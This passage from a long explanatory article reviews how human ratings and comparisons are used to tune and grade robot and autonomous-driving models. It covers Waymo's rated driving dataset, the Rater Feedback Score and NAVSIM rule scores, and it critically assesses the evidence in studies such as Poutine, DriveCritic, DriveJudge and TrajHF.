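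| Comparisons and reasons | 73% | 68% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75% | 82% |
| Comparisons, reasons and penalty | 78% | 73% |

Comparisons alone did not improve on the hand-written reward. Adding reasons helped, but the penalty helped more and required no extra work. Results were similar when three people judged pairs of drives without knowing which policy had produced each one. At a weight of 0.1, they chose the policy trained on comparisons alone 33% of the time, the one with reasons 65% and the one with the penalty 68%. With so few test drives, the smaller differences could be chance, but the study gives little support for collecting reasons before trying the penalty.

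### Tuning vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions in words into robot movements. OmniVLA, one of the three models in the walking-robot experiment, is of this type. Its successes rose from 4 to 12 out of 15, which is direct evidence that human comparisons can improve such a model on a real robot, although the task was choosing a path rather than handling objects.

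Other researchers train these models on preferences without having people compare clips. *NORA-1.5* (2025) gets its preference rewards from the robot's actions and from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. *VISTA* (2026) trains a model to prefer actions that follow a visual track, so that its movements depend more on what the camera shows. Neither approach needs a million human answers, but the preferences can only be as good as the predictions or tracks they are based on.

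In *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025), a person assists the robot while it works, and the algorithm learns which actions to prefer from the record of that collaboration. This suits a person who can step in when a robot is about to drop a cup but has no time to watch hundreds of pairs of videos. The experiments covered only models that generate actions one piece at a time, so it is unclear whether the method would work for diffusion policies.

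## Human ratings of recorded driving

Researchers could test whether human comparisons had improved a walking robot by letting it walk and risk bumping into a desk. With cars, they mostly work from recordings. People look at a recorded traffic scene and judge several paths the car could have taken over the next few seconds.

Human ratings help engineers grade and tune *end-to-end* driving models, neural networks that turn camera images directly into a path, usually a list of positions for the next four or five seconds. Engineers first train such a model to imitate recorded driving and then tune it. To tune or grade the model, they measure how good its paths are using human ratings, distance from the recorded path, or scores calculated from written rules.

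### Why distance and rules misjudge rare events

The usual distance measure is the average gap between the model's path and the one the recorded car took, so it treats the recorded path as the only right answer. If the driver steered left around a fallen box, a path that passes it just as safely on the right gets a large error. Two paths with the same small error can also differ in safety. *DriveDPO* gives the example of emergency braking, where a path that ends two metres beyond the human driver's may hit the car in front, while one that ends two metres short is safe.

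Rule-based driving scores check for specific faults. A common one, the Predictive Driver Model Score, comes from a benchmark called NAVSIM:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and DAC falls to 0 if the car leaves the road. EP measures progress, TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, and C measures comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WOD-E2E* that this kind of score fails in rare events. A car may have to leave the road to avoid a crash, and a program can't calculate the time to a collision with something as shapeless as a flock of birds. The table applies the formula to two such events.

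| Event | Response | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist falls into the lane | Stay in lane and hit the cyclist | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | 0 |
| A cyclist falls into the lane | Swerve onto the verge and miss the cyclist | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| Birds on the road, missing from the scene's annotations | Drive on at full speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birds on the road, missing from the scene's annotations | Brake hard | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

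The score can't tell the crash from the escape, and it prefers driving into the birds.

An extended version of the score adds rules for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. *SUV* (2026) explains that this version also ignores any rule on which the recorded human driver scored 0, so a model may swerve onto the verge if the driver did. This answers part of the objection, but a model still loses its whole score for swerving where the driver braked. The exemption also excuses a model for repeating the driver's mistakes.

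### Rating three paths at a critical moment

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built its dataset to test driving models on rare events. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, recorded by eight cameras with a 360-degree view around the car. The researchers use a sample of 6.4 million miles of driving logs to explain how they selected segments. Automatic filters kept 0.1% of that distance, and people then kept about 30% of what was left, or 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a public competition on the dataset, gives a frequency of under 0.003%, but the two filtering steps support the higher figure. The segments fall into 11 categories, such as construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road.

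The rating procedure has four steps:

1. A labeller watches the segment and marks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has started to respond.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. A program sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually keeps fewer than 12.
3. The labeller picks three, including at least one that seems right for the situation. The other two should show different behaviour and may be worse.
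4. The labeller scores each of the three from 0 to 10.

Raters can move back and forth through the recording and see where each path would have crossed those of other road users. This makes collisions easier to spot, but it also gives raters hindsight, so overtaking on a blind bend looks harmless if the recording shows that nothing was coming. The other road users also move as they did in the recording, so a rater has to imagine whether a driver would have braked for the car.

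Only the 479 validation segments and the 1,505 test segments have ratings, and Waymo keeps the test ratings hidden. Outside researchers who want to train on human judgement therefore have only 479 rated moments, and they need to keep some for testing. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes one such split, with 120 moments for training and 358 for testing.

### The rubric puts numbers back in

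Each path starts with 10 points, and the rater subtracts points for faults:

| Fault | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Unsafe, such as a collision or near miss | 2 |
| Illegal | 2 |
| Late reaction | 2 |
| Unnecessary, sudden or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Inefficient, such as hesitation or a needless lane change | 1 |

A safety fault loses as many points as the two minor faults together. If the deductions are applied literally, a path that hits a cyclist but is otherwise faultless gets 8 points, the same as one that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. Raters are allowed to deduct more when several faults combine, to reflect how serious they are. They must have done this to reach the bottom of the scale, because all five standard deductions together leave 2 points.

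The designers of the simulated cancer trial had to decide how many points to deduct for a death, and Waymo had to make the same kind of decision about collisions in its rubric. Scores for the three paths can show whether the second-best is nearly as good as the best or dangerous, which a ranking alone could not. In the published ratings, the best of the three paths always has at least 6 points, which the researchers treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. Many of the third-ranked paths score below 6.

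Publishing the rubric at least lets people dispute it. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, had complained that without a public rubric nobody could tell what separated a 7 from an 8. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds that preference labels depend on the raters' instructions and on how the scenario is framed. If the rubric had deducted points differently, the same raters could have ranked some paths in the same scenes in the opposite order.

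### The Rater Feedback Score

A model's path will rarely coincide with one of the three that people rated. The Rater Feedback Score therefore gives a path the full rating of a reference path if it stays within a certain distance of it. For a reference that starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the tolerances are:

| | To the side | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
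| After 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 metres per second. Outside the tolerance, the score drops quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

d is the error divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction gives the larger result. Suppose the reference path scored 10 and the model's path is 1.2 m to one side of it after three seconds and 2.16 m after five. Then d is 1.2 both times, and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. If the gaps are 1.5 m and 2.7 m, d is 1.5 and the formula gives 3.2, but the path gets 4, the lowest possible score. At three seconds, the score drops from full marks to the minimum as the gap grows from 1 m to about 1.4 m.

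Xu and colleagues score a path against whichever reference gives it the most points, average the results at three and five seconds, and then apply the minimum score of 4. A model's overall score is the mean of its average scores in the 11 categories.

The competition page describes a slightly different calculation, which uses the *closest* reference. A path within tolerance of both a 10-point and a 6-point reference, but closer to the second, would get 6 instead of 10. The page also applies the minimum only to paths outside every tolerance, so a model that closely follows a path rated 2 gets 2 points, while one that turns the wrong way gets 4. Later papers also disagree on the range. *GGDriver* (2026) gives it as 4 to 10 and *SUV* as 0 to 10.

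Three reference paths are better than one, but the score still depends on distance from them. An unrated fourth path that is just as safe gets the same 4 points as a serious mistake. The tolerance also treats errors ahead and behind alike, which was *DriveDPO*'s objection to the older distance measure. If the best reference brakes from 40 km/h and stops 3 m short of a pedestrian, a path that stops 3.5 m later is within the tolerance and gets full marks, although it would hit the pedestrian.

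### Testing the score against a simulator

Xu and colleagues checked the Rater Feedback Score in Waymax, a driving simulator. They made the simulated car follow scored paths while other road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, road departures, progress and similar quantities. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports that ranking paths by the score gave the same best path as the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for ranking them by distance from the recorded path.

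This is good evidence that the human ratings contain information that distance does not. It is weaker evidence on whether people judge better than rules do, because the simulator's assessment was itself based on rules. One of them was against leaving the road, so a rater who rightly approved of a swerve onto the verge would have counted as wrong.

Across 19 competition entries, smaller distance errors were only weakly associated with better human-based scores. In a later table in *DriveMA* (2026), the model FROST-Drive has an average distance error of 3.57 m and a Rater Feedback Score of 7.86, while Swin-Trajectory has a smaller error, 2.81 m, but a lower score, 7.54.

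### What training on the ratings added

Three of the leading entries in the 2025 competition started from versions of the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5, and differed in how their designers trained them:

| Model | Driving data | Reward in final tuning | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Waymo's, nuPlan and nuScenes | Distance from the recorded path | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | Waymo's only | No reinforcement learning | 7.736 |
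| Poutine | Waymo's and CoVLA | Rater Feedback Score | 7.986 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the measure used in the final test. That is plausible, but the table isn't enough evidence for it. HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning, beat AutoVLA, so the data and other design choices evidently mattered a great deal.

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, provide a cleaner comparison because they also entered their model before its final tuning. They had trained this version to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare events from Waymo, with explanations written by a larger model. It scored 7.91. In the final tuning, the model produced eight paths for each rated moment, and training then made the paths that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The tuned model scored 7.99.

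The human ratings added 0.08 points, less than a fifth of Poutine's lead over AutoVLA. Leaving out the Japanese recordings had lowered the untuned model's validation score by 0.17 points. A model would gain about 0.08 points by improving from 4 points to 10 in one scene out of 75. Still, the ratings covered only 479 moments, and in a separate test the gain also appeared on 63 rated moments that Rowe and colleagues had left out of training.

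*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that tuning a model on rewards may make it overfit to a metric's thresholds. A model tuned on human ratings could learn to aim between two highly rated paths so that it stays within tolerance of either.

On the validation set, the paths the recorded cars took scored 8.13, and Poutine scored 8.12 before tuning. In May 2026, *DriveMA* reported 8.079 on the hidden test set. These models score close to the recordings, but the score covers one five-second path per scene, whereas the recorded car had to keep driving safely afterwards.

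### Which of two paths is better

*DriveCritic* collected comparisons instead of scores. Song and colleagues searched NAVSIM for scenes in which a human driver had scored poorly on lane keeping or progress, and paired each human path with one from a fixed library. One of the researchers then judged which path was better in each of 1,166 test pairs.

In 663 of these pairs, one path kept to its lane and the other made more progress, for example by moving over to pass a stopped vehicle. The annotator chose the human path in 91.7% of them. In the other 503 pairs, the human path made less progress but the two paths were equally good on every other rule. The annotator chose the human path in only 60.4% of these. Some drivers had slowed down for a good reason and others were just slow, so copying human driving isn't always right either.

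The extended rule-based score agreed with the annotator on 41.4% of pairs, worse than guessing. The researchers had looked for scenes where the score was likely to fail, so this result doesn't show how well it does on ordinary roads. In the second group, the score always picks the faster path, which the annotator chose in only 39.6% of pairs.

Song and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to make the choice, and it agreed with the annotator 76.0% of the time. Always choosing the human path would have matched the annotator 78.2% of the time, although the model's input didn't identify the human path. When the researchers swapped the order of the two paths, about 18% of the model's answers changed. The annotator had discarded pairs that were too hard to judge, and nobody measured whether a second person would agree. The researchers produced most of the training labels without human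 judgement, by assuming that the human path was better in the first kind of pair and asking GPT-5 about the second.

### Teaching a program when to ignore a rule

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked people whether the driving in a recording was reasonable in that situation. They selected recordings in which human drivers had scored badly on the rules, collected answers for 10,732 segments and divided these into 33,577 two-second windows. That is more segments than Waymo's raters scored, but each has one yes-or-no answer instead of three ratings. The annotators considered the driving unreasonable in only 15.3% of windows, so they usually found it reasonable despite its poor score on the rules.

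DriveJudge uses these answers to determine which rules should apply. If people approved of a drive that scored badly on lane keeping, the researchers took this as evidence that lane keeping didn't matter in that scene. They trained a vision-language model to recognise such scenes, while ordinary code still calculates distances and checks for collisions. Suppose a car crosses the centre line to pass a stopped truck, and scores 0 on lane keeping and 1 on each of progress, time to collision and comfort. With equal weights, its average is 0.75. If the model marks lane keeping as not applicable, the average of the other three scores is 1.

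On new recordings, a reasonable drive scored higher than an unreasonable one 79% of the time, compared with 58% under the extended rule-based score. This supports the idea that people can supply exceptions to written rules without writing the whole reward.

Sun and colleagues also report that DriveJudge chose the preferred path in 82.8% of DriveCritic's pairs, compared with 76.3% for the DriveCritic model. But they first removed 304 of the 1,166 pairs, which they considered ambiguous. The published figures show that the human path was the preferred one in all 304. It was preferred in 912 pairs before the removal. A measure that picks the path closer to the human one, and so always picks the human path, was right on 70.5% of the remaining 862 pairs. The human path was therefore preferred in 608 of those, which is 304 fewer than before.

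That number is also exactly how many times the annotator had chosen a slower human path over a faster one, so the filter seems to have removed all of those cases. If so, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining pair that differs only in progress, and the test doesn't measure whether DriveJudge can recognise when a driver is right to go slowly.

### Where training comparisons come from

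Human judgements are expensive, so many teams that tune driving models on preferences get the preferences from other sources. A survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, calls the construction of preference pairs the central design choice in this kind of tuning.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with the carmaker Li Auto on a method called TrajHF, described in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used records of drivers taking over from an automated car, sorted into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to find scenes in which driving style mattered. They then collected recordings of aggressive human driving in such scenes. The reward for a new path depended on how close it was to the recorded one, with equal weight on the average distance and the distance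 at the end. The training used people's choice of style and their demonstrations, but no comparisons between paths.

Li and colleagues did use comparisons to test the result. Five professional annotators watched 199 scenes without knowing which model had produced each path, and judged which path was more aggressive. The tuned model was better than the original or tied with it 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a model tuned by ordinary imitation. Counting ties as successes makes these figures hard to interpret, because an unchanged model would tie every time and score 100%.

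A takeover can also serve directly as a comparison, since the driver rejected what the car was about to do and did something else. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses takeovers this way, with a variant of direct preference optimization. No public records of real takeovers were available, so the "expert" in its experiments is PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving program with perfect information about a simulated world. PDM-Lite takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs too much from the model's. The method improved on the previous best driving score in the simulator by 12.5%, which is a useful result about learning from corrections, although the preferences came from PDM-Lite's rules rather than from human drivers.

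In *DriveDPO*, formulas choose the preferred and rejected paths in each pair. The preferred path has the best combination of closeness to the human driver and rule-based score. The rejected path looks similar but has a low safety score, such as one that follows the human driver closely but clips a parked car. The researchers didn't use the worst candidate because it would be too easy to reject. The tuned model scored 90.0 out of 100 on the NAVSIM rules, 2.0 points more than the best earlier method that learned from rule-based scores. The same rules had helped to choose its training pairs, so this result can't show that people would prefer its driving. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use no pairs. They calculate a reward for each path, label the path desirable above −0.6 and undesirable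 below −1.0, and train on those labels.

Vision-language models are the newest source of preferences. Yang and colleagues describe VL-DPO, which uses one to generate preference pairs and save human work. How closely a model's preferences match human judgement depends on its instructions. In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 55% of all pairs when given a general prompt. With instructions based on the annotator's own guidelines, it agreed on 82% of the pairs that differed only in progress. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, but they suggest that the guidelines covered much of what the annotator preferred.

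Of these methods, only Poutine was tuned on people's judgements of alternative paths, which were given as scores. TrajHF learned from human examples of a driving style that people had chosen. A vision-language model's answers are predictions of what people would prefer, and researchers can check them against people's real answers. The preferences in TakeAD, DriveDPO and the threshold method are derived from written reward rules, so they repeat any mistakes in those rules. If the rules give 0 to every path that leaves the road, no pair built from them will teach a car to swerve onto the verge, even when it should.

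### Personal style and other people's safety

TrajHF was meant to let a car drive in the style its user wants. In one scene Li and colleagues show, pedestrians or cyclists and a parked vehicle are ahead in the car's lane while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The original model stays behind the people on the road, while the tuned model moves into the opposite lane to pass them. In another scene, both models pass a vulnerable road user, but the tuned model passes much faster.

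The annotators judged whether these paths matched the requested style, so a closer pass could count as a success. The tuned model's results include distances and style judgements but no collision rate. Li and colleagues report a high rule-based score of 94.0 on NAVSIM, but for a model trained without the aggressive recordings, so the score is not evidence that the aggressive version is safe.

Giving passengers the driving style they ask for may cause less trouble than it seems, since Basu and colleagues found that people preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. But some people want aggressive driving, and one participant in the simulator studies accepted collisions in order to go faster. The comparisons also leave out the preferences of cyclists the car passes, and collecting more from the same passengers would only describe those passengers' wishes more accurately.

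Designers could set a minimum standard and let personal preferences decide only among the paths that meet it. In the earlier example, the tight pass had a clearance of 0.2 and the wide pass 0.8. If the car may never go below 0.5, it will choose the wide pass even for a passenger who cares only about progress. Someone other than the passenger should set that minimum. The ratings from Waymo's raters come closer to a public standard, because the raters judge safety and legality as outsiders. Researchers could also ask cyclists and pedestrians to rate the same scenes, since they may see a near miss where a driver sees an efficient pass.

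### From recordings to public roads

These teams report results from recordings and simulators, not from cars running the tuned models on public roads. Most of the tests are *open-loop*, meaning the model proposes a path but the recording continues unchanged. Such a test can't show how errors build up. If a car drifts slightly from the centre of its lane, its cameras record a different view, the model responds to that view, and the car may eventually leave the road. Xu and colleagues chose open-loop testing because simulating realistic camera images would have required too much computation. Sun and colleagues name the lack of closed-loop tests as a main limitation of their work, and Yang and colleagues list the shortage of tests in real vehicles among the field's main difficulties.

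Takeovers would be a natural measure for a road trial, because drivers already compare what the car does with what they would do. A company could count takeovers before and after tuning, on similar roads and with a safety driver. Fewer takeovers would show that the people inside the car objected less often. The company would also have to measure how closely and how fast the car passed cyclists to find out whether they were safer.
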